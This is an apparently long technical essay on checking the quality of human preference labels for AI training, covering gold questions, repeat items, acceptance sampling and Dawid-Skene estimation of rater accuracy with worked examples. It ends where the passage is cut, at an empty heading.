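Even 80 gold questions are a lot for one rater. At six minutes a pair, a rater completes about 400 pairs in a full-time week. If 5% of them are gold questions, the project collects 20 gold answers a week and takes four weeks to reach 80, which is most of a six-week contract. Raising the share to 20% gets there in one week, but then a fifth of the paid time yields no new labels. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler study this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for people who estimate quantities such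 as prices. When each person answers a limited number of questions, every gold question improves the estimate of that person's reliability but replaces a question the project wanted answered.

A project can settle for a coarser test. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 17, almost every fully committed rater passes, as do 77% of raters at η = 0.8 and 18% of those at η = 0.5. A rater who flips coins throughout has about one chance in 800 of passing, compared with one in four on a test of two gold questions where both answers must be right. A project can therefore use a week's worth of gold questions to catch serious neglect, but not to distinguish good work from slightly careless work.

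False alarms add up over repeated tests. If each weekly test wrongly fails 5% of careful raters, about a quarter of them will fail at least once in six weeks. Weekly results should therefore be combined into a running score, and a single failure should lead to more checks before any penalty.

How often to check also depends on what the rater gains from careful work. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) models students who grade one another's work while a teaching assistant re-grades some of it. Students earn a reward R only when the assistant checks their grade and the two grades match. If careful grading takes effort k, measured in the same units as R, and raises the chance of a match by g, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a check is at least k/(Rg).

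For preference pairs shown in random order, g is c/2. Suppose the reward is ten times the cost of a careful judgement. On pairs with p = q = 0.97, the project must check about 23% of labels. On pairs with p = q = 0.7, the formula gives 125%, so at this reward careful work would not be worthwhile for annotators even if the project checked every label.

Zarkoob and colleagues also prove that the assistant has less work if the chance of a check depends on the grade reported. This helps when one grade is more common than the other, because a lazy student can report the common one. Shuffling responses makes A and B equally common, so a preference project gains nothing by checking them at different rates, though it might gain by checking ties at a different rate. The proof assumes that students calculate their best strategy, and nobody has shown that raters respond to checking rates so exactly.

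### Checking a batch instead of a person

Often a company only has to decide whether to accept this week's delivery from a vendor. Klie and colleagues show that small audits are imprecise even for labels that are simply right or wrong. If 10% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, inspecting 100 gives a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, and inspecting 200 gives 3.75. On clear pairs, where a careless label is wrong half the time, a 10% error rate corresponds to η = 0.8. With 100 labels inspected, η could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9.

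One recommended method is acceptance sampling, which comes from factory inspection and decides whether a batch is good enough without measuring its exact error rate. The buyer of the labels chooses an error rate it is happy with, a higher one it won't tolerate, and how much risk it will accept of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. In the simplest version, an expert inspects a fixed number of labels and rejects the batch if more than a set number are wrong. In the sequential version, the expert inspects one label at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch, or once the number inspected reaches a set limit.

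Klie and colleagues simulated the fixed and sequential plans on two datasets with known errors, treating a 2% error rate as good and 5% as bad. On a set of news sentences in which 6.4% had errors, the fixed plan required inspecting 278 sentences, while the sequential plan with a limit required 98 on average. On film reviews with 2% errors, the figures were 305 and 155. Batches near the boundary between good and bad take longer to decide. No one has yet tried the method in a live labelling project.

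Preference labels need a different definition of an error, because a label that differs from the expert's may still be reasonable. For ambiguous items, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* suggests judging whether the label makes sense at all. The expert would then count a label as an error only if no careful rater could have given it. If 30% of pairs have a clear winner and careless labels are coin flips, error rates of 2% and 5% correspond to commitment rates of about 0.87 and 0.67. A buyer who copies the 5% limit from another field may unknowingly accept raters who skim a third of their work.

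### Acting on failures and refreshing the pool

When a rater fails a check against gold questions, project staff should look first at the questions. If many good raters miss the same one, the answer key is probably wrong or the guidelines are unclear, and staff should drop the question and correct everyone's score. If only one rater made the mistakes, someone should read them for a pattern. A rater who consistently rewards length or overlooks safety problems may have misunderstood the instructions, and giving feedback costs less than replacing the rater.

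*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* says a project can respond to poor scores by retraining the rater, sending the batch back for re-labelling, or removing the rater from the project. Of the papers it reviewed, 13% reported removing raters and 8% reported giving them feedback. A project can also promote raters with good scores to reviewing other people's work.

A failed check doesn't show whether the rater lacked care or knowledge. To find out, the project can give the rater a fresh set of similar questions and tell them that it is a test. If the score rises sharply, the rater has the knowledge and was probably careless before. If it stays low, the project needs to train the rater or assign them different material.

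Raters can learn to recognise gold questions that a project reuses, so the project should regularly retire questions and add new ones. It should also review the pool whenever the guidelines change, because a new rule on length or refusals can make a trusted answer wrong.

### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold question should have a nearly certain answer and look like the ordinary items.

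The first criterion follows from the agreement formula, because a mismatch on a close pair may be an honest difference of opinion. In one example from HelpSteer, two responses to "What is the history of the bed?" cover much the same ground at similar length, so a careful rater could choose either. The second criterion matters because if a rater behaves differently on test items, the score won't measure the quality of the rest of their work.

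To find suitable items at scale, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to predict the probability that people will prefer each response in the unlabelled pairs. They take the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50% as candidates and suggest that experts filter them. They recommend a pool of a few tens to a hundred questions.

They tested the idea on six preference datasets. On the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time for most datasets. Two other reward models showed the same pattern. Some of the match arises because they kept only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4.

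A match rate of 90% is also too low for an answer key. If a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, a perfectly careful rater scores 90%. A rater at η = 0.8, who guesses on a fifth of the items and gets half of those right, also scores 90% against a perfect key. The project could not tell these two raters apart by their scores, so the expert filter is necessary.

The two criteria also conflict. In a project made up mostly of close calls, the pairs with the most confident reward model predictions will be the least like the rest of the queue.

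### The Prolific experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared their gold questions with instructed attention checks, a standard survey research tool that tells participants which option to select. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each to judge which response was safer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine pairs were test items.

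All 90 participants received a base payment and could earn a bonus half as large by answering two test items correctly. For 45 of them, the test items were ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model was more than 99.99% confident. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select to get the bonus. The measure of quality was accuracy on the other seven pairs.

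| Test items | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions were better than the instructed checks at distinguishing accurate raters from inaccurate ones. The experiment does not show that gold questions made anyone work harder, because both groups had the same bonus at stake and there was no comparison group without test items or without a bonus.

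The four-point difference between the two gaps is also small for a study of this size. Each person judged seven pairs, so one mistake moved their accuracy by 14 points. Even if each group had split evenly into people who passed and people who failed, the difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about five points from chance alone.

The wider gap may also reflect differences in skill or understanding, not just care. A gold question requires the same judgement as the ordinary pairs, while an instructed check tests whether the participant noticed a sentence. Someone who read everything but misunderstood "safer" would get both the gold questions and the ordinary pairs wrong, but pass the instructed check. This isn't a drawback for a company that only wants accurate labels, but it matters if the company plans to treat a failed gold question as proof of idleness.

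The seven ordinary pairs were easy as well. Liu, Cai and colleagues kept only those where a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90%, so that they could measure accuracy. The result doesn't show how the same people would judge close calls.

### Easy questions and close calls

Most pairs with nearly certain answers are easy. In one pair from the experiment, the user asks how to smuggle weapons across a border. One response starts by suggesting a hiding place, and the other starts by advising the user not to do it. An annotator can tell which is safer from the first sentence of each.

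The commitment-rate model can't represent this problem because it holds η constant across items. A rater might glance at every pair, pick the winner when it is obvious, and guess when it isn't. If 30% of the pairs are obvious, this rater's true commitment rate is at most 0.3, yet the rate estimated from the gold score will be close to 1. The guesses all fall on the close pairs, where corrupted labels did the most damage to a reward model in Wu's experiments.

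Choosing the questions with a reward model adds a bias. If the model favours long responses, the pairs on which it is most confident will tend to have long winners. Let s be the share of gold questions that a cheap cue gets right. A rater who judges a share η of the pairs properly and follows the cue on the rest scores

$$\eta+(1-\eta)s$$

With s = 0.5, the cue is no better than a coin flip. With s = 0.9, a rater who reads only a fifth of the pairs and follows the cue on the rest scores 92%. A manager who assumed that careless answers were coin flips would infer a commitment rate of 0.84 from that score. A rater who hands the pairs to an AI system may do better still, since the AI and the reward model are likely to agree on exactly these items.

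Before the check questions go live, a project can test whether raters could pass them by using a shortcut. It should calculate the score a rater would get by always picking the longer response, the refusal, the response with more formatting, or the response a common AI model chooses. If a cue such as length scores well, the project should add questions on which that cue gives the wrong answer until it scores about 50%. Doing the same for an AI model's choices would require finding many pairs that the model gets wrong, and those are the pairs that most need human judgement.

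### Hard questions with known answers

The solution is to look for pairs that are hard but not ambiguous, such as those in which the more fluent response contains one dangerous mistake. Most people who skim will prefer that response, but anyone who checks its claims will not, and experts can prove that the mistake is a mistake.

To find such pairs, two or more experts can label pairs independently and write down their reasons. When they disagree, they discuss the pair and add it to the pool only if one side accepts that it missed something specific that the guidelines treat as decisive. An expert may concede only out of deference, so another expert should then read the pair and confirm the reason without being told who argued for which side.

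Project staff can also construct a test pair by taking two responses that reviewers consider about equally good and planting an error in one, such as a wrong dose, a reversed step in a proof or an invented quotation. They then know which response is worse, and they can plant errors equally often in the longer and the shorter response. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe a similar early method, programmatic gold, which Oleson and colleagues proposed in 2011. It generates new test questions by altering previously labelled data, and people audit the alterations.

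The error in a constructed pair must be serious enough to outweigh anything a reader might like about the flawed response, so trusted raters should try each pair first. The error must also resemble the mistakes that language models make, or raters will learn to look for the wrong thing. A pool with only factual errors rewards fact-checking but doesn't test whether raters check tone, relevance and completeness.

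Hard questions are also less efficient for judging individuals, because careful people sometimes miss the error. If trusted raters find it 80% of the time, c falls to 0.6, and telling η = 0.8 from η = 1 takes about 530 questions instead of 80. No single rater can answer that many, but 53 raters can answer ten each. It makes sense to use easy gold questions to catch individual neglect, and to pool the answers to hard ones to estimate how careful the whole workforce is when the work is difficult.

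If the annotators' pooled score on difficult pairs falls well below the trusted raters' score while their scores on easy pairs stay high, they are probably skimming the difficult pairs or lack the knowledge to judge them. The project can then inspect more of their work on those pairs or allow more time for it. Neither experts nor planted errors can supply an answer for pairs on which careful people would split evenly. For those pairs, the project can at most ask the same rater again and see whether they make the same choice.

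## Asking the same question twice

Repeat items let a project test raters on pairs that have no trusted answer. The project shows a rater the same pair twice, some time apart, and records whether they pick the same response both times. Raters don't have to agree with each other, so one who likes short answers and one who likes long ones can disagree on every pair and still both score 100%.

People can answer consistently when asked twice and still disagree a lot with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were in meaning, on a five-point scale. Agreement between them was low (α = 0.33), but when each person rated three pairs again, they gave the same rating in 19 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also found, in one case study, that much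 of the disagreement came from stable differences between raters.

### Setting up the repeats

The project should draw repeats at random from the rater's finished labels, so the score reflects ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, spread across types of content, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job.

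They also recommend at least 20 other items between the two showings, and a separate session if possible. Gaps vary widely in practice. The similarity study left at least 12 items between showings, while the translation raters in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) went back to the same documents after two months. Raters may remember their first answer if the gap is short, but they may have learned something if it is long. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies how annotators' competence develops by comparing their labels on the same texts before and after a period of annotation work. In a six-week contract, a gap of several days is a reasonable compromise, provided the guidelines don't change in between.

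The second showing should swap the positions of the two responses. The project then scores a match when the rater picks the same text both times. If raters can declare a tie, the project should decide beforehand how to score a change from a preference to a tie.

### What a match measures

Liu, Wang and colleagues extend the commitment-rate model to repeats. On a pair that the rater doesn't judge with care, the two labels match half the time. On a pair that the rater does judge with care, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) allows for honest changes of mind. A δ of 0 means that a careful rater always gives the same answer, and a δ of 1 means that their second answer is unrelated to their first. Averaging over careful and careless items gives

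$$P(\text{match})=\eta\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\Big)+\frac{1-\eta}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With δ = 0.1, a fully committed rater matches 95% of the time and a rater with η = 0.8 matches 86%. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 107 repeats, by the same approximation as for expert checks. A rater who completes 400 pairs a week, 5% of them repeats, would need more than five weeks to reach that number. Twenty repeats are enough for a coarser test. With a pass mark of 17 matches, 98% of fully committed raters pass, as do 70% of those at η = 0.8 and 16% of those at η = 0.5.

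The formula assumes that a rater who is careful with a pair the first time is also careful the second time. If raters decide independently each time whether to be careful, both labels are careful only η² of the time. A rater with η = 0.8 would then give the same label on 79% of repeats, and a manager using the formula would estimate their commitment rate at 0.64.

### When repeats beat expert checks

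The formula is the one for matching an expert, (1 + cη)/2, with 1 − δ in place of c. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that repeats give a more precise estimate of η when 1 − δ is larger than the average c, which happens when careful raters agree with themselves more often than with the expert. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so repeats would have been the better check there if careful raters repeated their own choices more often than that.

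Liu, Wang and colleagues also used preference probabilities estimated from two real datasets to compare the error of a repeat test, at several values of δ, with the smallest error any expert check could achieve. Repeat tests did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close. The comparison is generous to expert checks because it assumes the best possible one, but it also assumes values for δ instead of measuring how often real raters change their minds.

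On close pairs, the advantage of repeats over expert checks depends on why the pairs are close. If half of careful raters firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, matching an expert is no evidence of care, but a careful rater will match their own first label every time. If each rater is torn and could choose either one on a given day, a careful rater will match their first label only half the time, so repeats are as uninformative as expert checks.

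### How often people change their minds

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeated their own preference judgments. Participants compared AI responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so switching from a preference to a tie counted as a change.

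If these ten people were fully careful, 68% implies δ = 0.64, far above 0.1. The number of repeats needed to tell η = 0.8 from η = 1 rises steeply with δ:

| How often a careful rater repeats their choice | δ | Match rate at η = 0.8 | Repeats needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (assumed) | 0.10 | 86% | about 107 |
| 85% (assumed) | 0.30 | 78% | about 330 |
| 74% (strong preferences) | 0.52 | 69% | about 960 |
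| 68% (all 75 pairs) | 0.64 | 64% | about 1,900 |
| 59% (slight preferences) | 0.83 | 57% | about 8,900 |

The lower rows are based on few people, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A match rate of 68% also fits a very different explanation, that δ is 0.1 and the participants judged only 40% of the pairs carefully. Repeats measure the product η(1 − δ), so they can't separate η from δ. To estimate δ, a project has to give the same repeats to a few people it trusts to judge carefully.

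If a rater compares three responses to one prompt in pairs, a project can test the rater's consistency without repeating a question. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) bases a measure on this idea because having people re-assess items takes time and money. A rater who answers at random contradicts themselves in only a quarter of such triples, compared with half of repeated questions, so a project needs more triples than repeats to catch them.

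### Raters without settled views

Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. Converse found an early sign of them when people asked the same question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues review the later research. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey shifts the answers sharply. Non-attitudes don't predict what people do or fit with their other opinions, and even well-informed people have them on questions they have never considered. In the political scientist John Zaller's less stark account, people hold many considerations on a topic and answer from whichever come to mind, so they may answer differently a week later even though they have views.

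Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets where people give scores on a 100-point scale. In one of them, PRISM, people score AI responses in conversation. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had scored responses to two near-identical prompts. In 136 of these cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response both times, and in 44 of those the response also came from the same model.

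They sorted these 44 cases by content, judging 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They called this a non-attitude because no plausible preference could explain it. But a rater clicking without reading could leave the same scores, so we can't tell from the sorting how many of the 25 cases came from carelessness.

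In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are. Some prompts make the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings on these prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The paper's main results come from a measure that doesn't use repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings within the theme by the variance expected from random sets of that rater's ratings. A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. They then split the raters at the median, so filtering removed half of them.

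The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half therefore raises the overall mean by only half that gap, about 6.6 points, not by the full 13.2 points that the abstract attributes to filtering.

The study also reports that filtering flipped the majority harm label of 18.6% of prompts. It repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict, with scores split at 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% may combine the two counts, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of the labels. Some of those flips would probably occur with any random half of the raters, because close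 majorities are easily overturned.

Ghafouri and colleagues favour the explanation that the filter removed people with unsettled views rather than careless raters, partly because raters who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. They found no separate cluster of bad raters, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. They also argue that the lean towards milder harm ratings is more systematic than noise, but carelessness could produce it too. Random scores on a 100-point scale average about 50, so careless raters would lower the mean on prompts that careful people score above 50.

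The filter may also have removed careful people. A theme such as privacy can contain both an innocent question and a request for help with stalking. A rater who considers what each prompt asks for will give them very different scores, while one who reacts only to the topic will score them alike and look more consistent. Repeating the exact same prompts would help, because the careful rater would give each one much the same score again.

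### Consistent without being careful

The repeat formula treats careless labels as coin flips. Suppose instead that a rater judges a share η of the pairs properly and picks the longer response on the rest. The longer response is the same one both times, so those labels always match, and the match rate becomes

$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\Big)+(1-\eta)=1-\frac{\eta\delta}{2}$$

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater scores 95% and one who never reads the responses scores 100%, so the score now rises as effort falls. Comparisons among three responses have the same weakness, because a rater who ranks by length never contradicts themselves. Repeated questions therefore detect guessing but miss any shortcut that gives the same answer twice.

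A rater can also pass by remembering their earlier answers. One who flips a coin on every new pair but remembers four fifths of their first answers will match 90% of the time, for which the formula gives η = 0.89. Unaided memory for these decisions may be poor, since people in Wu's experiment noticed only 9% of the occasions on which the researcher swapped their choice, but a rater who expects repeats can keep notes.

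Very stable labels can be a warning sign. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert reader with three families of AI models on dividing Sumerian myths into segments and labelling each one. When the expert repeated the task months later, they put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. Shvets suggests that human labels as stable as the boundaries would look like a model's. The study had only one human reader, so this is a reason to inspect unusually stable labels but not a basis for setting a threshold.

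### What swapped order and timing add

A rater who always clicks the left-hand response would match their earlier choice on every repeat shown in the original order and on none shown in the swapped order. Swapping also helps distinguish random clicking from a habit of clicking one side. A mismatch after a swap means the rater clicked the same side both times. If they are choosing at random, these mismatches will be split about evenly between left and right, whereas a rater who always clicks left will have all of them on the left. Swapping doesn't catch a rater who always picks the longer response, because they will choose the same text whichever side it is on.

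Ordinary labels can also reveal a rater's habit of favouring one position, if the project randomizes the order of the responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people picked the second response almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges leaned towards it. An even split across the workforce can hide some raters who favour the first response and others who favour the second, so the project should calculate the split for each rater.

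Response times are harder to interpret. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people each judged ten preference pairs. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. People who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315), but both groups read almost the same share of the words. People often skipped the ends of responses, particularly responses they went on to reject.

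Slow reading may mean that the pair is hard to judge, and a rater may leave a response unfinished because it is bad enough to reject early. The study measured agreement, which is an imperfect measure of care, and its mouse interface slowed people down. Reading times are most useful for identifying labels submitted too quickly for the rater to have read both responses. The two responses in an average HelpSteer3 item total nearly 600 words, which nobody can read in 15 seconds. Setting a higher minimum time would mostly teach raters to leave the page open.

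Labeling time is more informative when a project also has raters label some pairs twice. If a rater's two labels differ, quick answers suggest guessing and slow ones suggest a close call. Quick labels that match on a long, difficult pair could come from a shortcut, such as judging by length or formatting, which the project can look for in the rater's other choices.

### If consistency earns a bonus

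Liu, Wang and colleagues consider a contract that pays a bonus when a rater gives the same answer both times on at least k of n repeated questions. If the bonus requires at least 19 matches out of 20, a fully careful rater with δ = 0.1 earns it 74% of the time, while a rater who always picks the longer response earns it every time. If careful raters repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest, 92% of them would miss the bonus even if it required only 17 matches.

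If a bonus depended on giving the same label both times, an honest rater who noticed a factual error on the second reading would have to choose between correcting the label and keeping the bonus. Raters could also protect their pay by writing down their answers or following a simple rule, which would make their labels more consistent but no more careful. A project can avoid this by leaving repeats out of the pay formula and following up a low consistency score with gold questions, which have known answers, on clear pairs. Raters who change their minds for a good reason then lose nothing.

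## Estimating each rater's accuracy from overlapping labels

Comparing a rater's labels with other people's labels on the same pairs can sometimes reveal a habit that those people don't share. It can catch habits that having the rater label a pair again would miss, because the rater would give the same answer every time. Many projects already collect overlapping labels, because they send each pair to several raters and keep the majority's choice.

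The simplest measure of a rater's accuracy is how often they agree with the majority, but this also depends on who else labelled the pairs. A rater who makes no mistakes but shares pairs with two people who answer at random will be outvoted about a quarter of the time. A latent-class model avoids this problem by estimating the true answers and the raters' accuracies together, so that labels from unreliable raters count for less.

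### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard version in 1979, for medical records in which several recorded answers from the same patient disagreed. They assumed that every item has one true answer, which nobody observes. Each rater j has a confusion matrix C, a small table whose entry C(t, k) is the chance that the rater answers k when the truth is t. Once the true answer is fixed, one rater's errors say nothing about another's. If π(t) is the share of items whose true answer is t, the chance of seeing a particular set of labels on one item is

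$$P(y_1,\dots,y_M)=\sum_t \pi(t)\prod_{j=1}^{M} C^{(j)}(t,y_j)$$

For preference pairs, the answers can be "left" and "right". A rater who identifies the better response in 60% of pairs and clicks left on the rest is correct on 100% of pairs where the left response is better and 60% of pairs where the right one is. The confusion matrix therefore shows position bias as well as accuracy.

Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that the full model often overfits small datasets. The simpler one-coin model gives each rater a single accuracy. It suits preference labels if the project shuffles the responses. Shuffling also makes the left and right responses correct equally often. On pairs with a clear answer, an accuracy of 90% again corresponds to a commitment rate of 0.8.

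### Expectation-maximization on a small table

Dawid and Skene fitted their model with an algorithm called expectation-maximization (EM). It alternates between working out how likely each answer is, given the raters' accuracies, and recalculating the accuracies, given those likelihoods. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho have all labelled the same 100 pairs:

| Who disagreed with the other two | Pairs | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final |
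|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 51 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Cho | 23 | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| Ben | 15 | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Ana | 11 | 70.1% | 50.9% |

The usual first estimate of a rater's accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree with the majority vote. Over these 100 pairs, that is 89% for Ana, 85% for Ben and 77% for Cho.

The expectation step uses these figures to calculate how likely the majority is to be right on each pair. On 11 pairs, Ana disagreed with both Ben and Cho. If Ben and Cho were right, the probability of this split is 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.11 = 0.072. If Ana was right, it is 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031. The chance that the majority was right is therefore 0.072/(0.072 + 0.031), or about 70%.

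The maximization step gives each rater partial credit. Ana now earns 0.299 of a correct answer on each of those 11 pairs, instead of nothing. Over all 100 pairs, her new accuracy is

$$\frac{51(0.994)+23(0.932)+15(0.827)+11(0.299)}{100}=87.8\%$$

The same calculation gives 82.4% for Ben and 72.4% for Cho. Repeating the two steps brings the three estimates to 90%, 80% and 70%, so the majority count had overstated Cho's accuracy by seven percentage points.

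Yet the model doesn't overturn any majority verdicts here. A lone rater overrules two others only if the lone rater's odds of being right exceed the product of the others' odds. Ana's odds are 9 to 1, while Ben's 4 and Cho's 2.33 multiply to 9.33, so when Ana disagrees with both, they are still right 50.9% of the time. With an overlap of three, a project often learns more from the model about its raters than about its answers. Here it also learns that 11 of the 100 majority labels are close to coin flips.

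EM can also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey of these methods, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. Analysts should therefore try several starting points.

### Why three raters are enough

The final figures can also come from simple algebra. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. With two equally common answers and independent errors, their agreement rate is

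$$a_{12}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

We can rescale accuracy and agreement so that chance level becomes zero, using q = 2p − 1 for each rater and m = 2a − 1 for each pair of raters. The equation then becomes m₁₂ = q₁q₂.

Ana and Ben agree on 74 of the 100 pairs, Ana and Cho on 66, and Ben and Cho on 62. The three values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third leaves only Ana's q, squared:

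$$q_{\text{Ana}}^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

Ana's q is therefore 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cho, or accuracies of 80% and 70%. Two raters would not have been enough, because a single agreement rate can't determine two accuracies.

The estimates are noisy. With 100 shared pairs, Ana's estimated accuracy has a standard error of about eight percentage points, compared with three for 100 gold questions. It takes about seven pairs shared with Ben and Cho to learn as much about her accuracy as from one gold question, though the shared pairs also produce labels the project can use.

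The algebra fails if Ben or Cho guesses at random, because the denominator is then zero. More generally, at least three raters must label enough of the same items, and their labels must carry some information about the truth. The agreement rates are also the same whether the raters' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% or 10%, 20% and 30%. To choose between these, the analyst has to assume that most raters beat chance, or know that a particular rater does. The assumption is usually safe, but it can fail on pairs in which the more fluent response hides a serious mistake. If most raters prefer the fluent response, the model will infer that it is the better one and underestimate the accuracy of the raters who found the mistake.

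In a large workforce, it also matters which raters label the same items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) suggests assigning work so that every two raters share some items. One reliable rater then helps to estimate everyone else's accuracy, even if nobody knows in advance who that rater is. Among 50 raters there are 1,225 pairs of raters. Giving each pair ten shared items takes about 4,100 items with three labels each, which is roughly a tenth of the labels that 50 full-time raters produce in a six-week contract at 400 items a week each.

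### When errors are not independent

Suppose Dev and Eli both pick the longer response every time, which is right on 60% of pairs. Fay judges each pair independently and is right on 80%. Dev and Eli agree on everything. Each agrees with Fay on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, so the values of m are 1, 0.12 and 0.12, and

$$q_{\text{Dev}}^2=\frac{1\times0.12}{0.12}=1,\qquad q_{\text{Fay}}=\frac{0.12}{1}=0.12$$

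The method estimates Dev's and Eli's accuracy at 100% and Fay's at 56%, even though Fay is the only one reading the responses. A manager who trusted these figures would dismiss Fay and keep the other two.

The manager can't tell from the labels whether the assumptions hold, because three raters supply only enough information to calculate their three accuracies. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, likewise notes that analysts can check for dependent errors only when they have more than three tests.

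Suppose a fourth rater, Gus, works independently and is also right on 80% of pairs. A model fitted to all four raters still estimates 100% accuracy for Dev and Eli, and 56% each for Fay and Gus. But two independent raters with 56% accuracy should agree on only 51% of pairs, and Fay and Gus agree on 68%. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* lists comparing predicted with observed agreement for every two raters as one of the standard checks. The gap shows that something is wrong with the model, but not which two raters to believe.

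Medical researchers often face this problem because they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. Albert and Dodd published an influential warning about it in 2004. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews their work and the simulations that followed. Estimated accuracies changed substantially with the kind of dependence between tests that the analyst assumed. With ten or fewer tests, the data rarely showed which kind was right, and preference projects seldom have ten labels per pair.

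In a simulation in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates and made their margins of error too narrow, but it did much less harm than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Treating one test as the truth is like scoring every rater against a single fallible expert.

An analyst can also build the dependence into the model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says knowledge of the dependence should ideally come from how the tests work. For raters, it might come from who trained together or works in the same office. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues describe a version that groups raters by how often they agree, estimates one answer per group, and then combines the groups' answers. Dev and Eli would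 then count roughly as one rater. But the analyst still can't tell from the labels which group is right. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) split raters into an honest and a colluding group, but they need either one trusted rater or an honest majority to tell which is which. Their method also requires more than four honest raters when there are two possible answers.

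### What a few trusted answers repair

Checking Dev, Eli and Fay against twenty trusted answers would show that the model is wrong to rate Dev and Eli 100% accurate. Dev and Eli would each get about 12 right, and Fay would get about 16.

The project should score these answers separately. If it only adds 20 trusted answers to a table of 100 pairs and runs EM again, the other 80 pairs outweigh them, and EM still estimates accuracy at about 91% for Dev and Eli and about 61% for Fay. The trusted answers also have to cover the full range of work, since Dev would do well on easy gold questions whose better response happened to be longer.

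Trusted answers can also make up for having too few raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two raters, both AI classifiers, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values for EM. With two raters, EM's estimates depend heavily on those starting values, so most of the information about accuracy comes from the 400 labels.

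### Difficult pairs and graded preferences

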